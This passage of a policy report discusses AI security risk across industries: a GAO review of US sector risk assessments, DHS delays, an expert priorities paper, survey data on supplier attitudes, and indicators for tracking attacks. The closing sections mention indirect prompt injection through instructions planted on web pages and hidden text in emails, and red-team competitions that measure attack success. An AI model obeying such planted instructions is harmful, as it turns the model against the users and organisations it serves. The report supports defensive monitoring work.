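Governments have only partly assessed which industries face the greatest risk. In the United States, the agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and water had to assess the risks of AI by January 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the federal audit office, examined 17 of these assessments. None measured both how likely an attack or failure was and how much harm it would do, so nobody can use the assessments to rank the sectors by risk.

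The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not fully cover these steps. MeriTalk quoted David Hinchman, the GAO director responsible, as saying that the agencies also had little past data. An agency needs records of earlier attacks to estimate how often someone will attack its AI, whereas it can estimate the harm from a failed water pump by studying the pump.

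DHS had issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this, then told GAO that the government had paused its wider infrastructure policy for a review. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish the work by March 31, 2027, more than two years after GAO's report.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect advanced AI systems to become more valuable targets, but they don't forecast which industries attackers will choose. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. It ranks information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security.

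AI suppliers seem less worried than their customers. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 35% of AI suppliers rated hostile uses of AI as a leading risk, compared with 50% of financial firms and 57% of financial regulators. The question seems to combine attacks on AI with attacks that use it. Still, if suppliers of shared products underestimate the danger, their customers can do little to improve those products.

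### Signs to watch

If shared products are attracting attackers, investigators should find the same attack at several customers of one supplier and rarely at similar companies that use a different product. A bank regulator could compare attack rates between customers of a large supplier and a small one, but it would need to know which banks use which products. The Bank of England planned another survey of AI in finance for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). That survey could show whether the market for specialised products is becoming more concentrated.

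If attacks become easy to tailor to particular products, the change should first appear in what criminals sell. A tool that writes false insurance claims for a named product would be much stronger evidence than another generator of hidden text for emails. Attacks on products with only a dozen customers would be another sign, since so few targets would rarely justify much preparation. Planted instructions on web pages should also become more varied than the few dozen templates that dominated the October 2025 collection. Google has since searched two to three billion pages a month for such text, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, so it could check whether those templates still dominate.

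If attackers are staying with general methods, breaches at companies with specialised AI should keep starting with stolen passwords, suppliers' tokens and unpatched software. The mix of industries among victims should also roughly match the mix among the general suppliers' customers. If attacks succeed less often in repeated tests, that would show that defences are improving, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their competition every quarter. The most useful tests would include the specialised products that banks and hospitals buy, with the permissions they have in real use.
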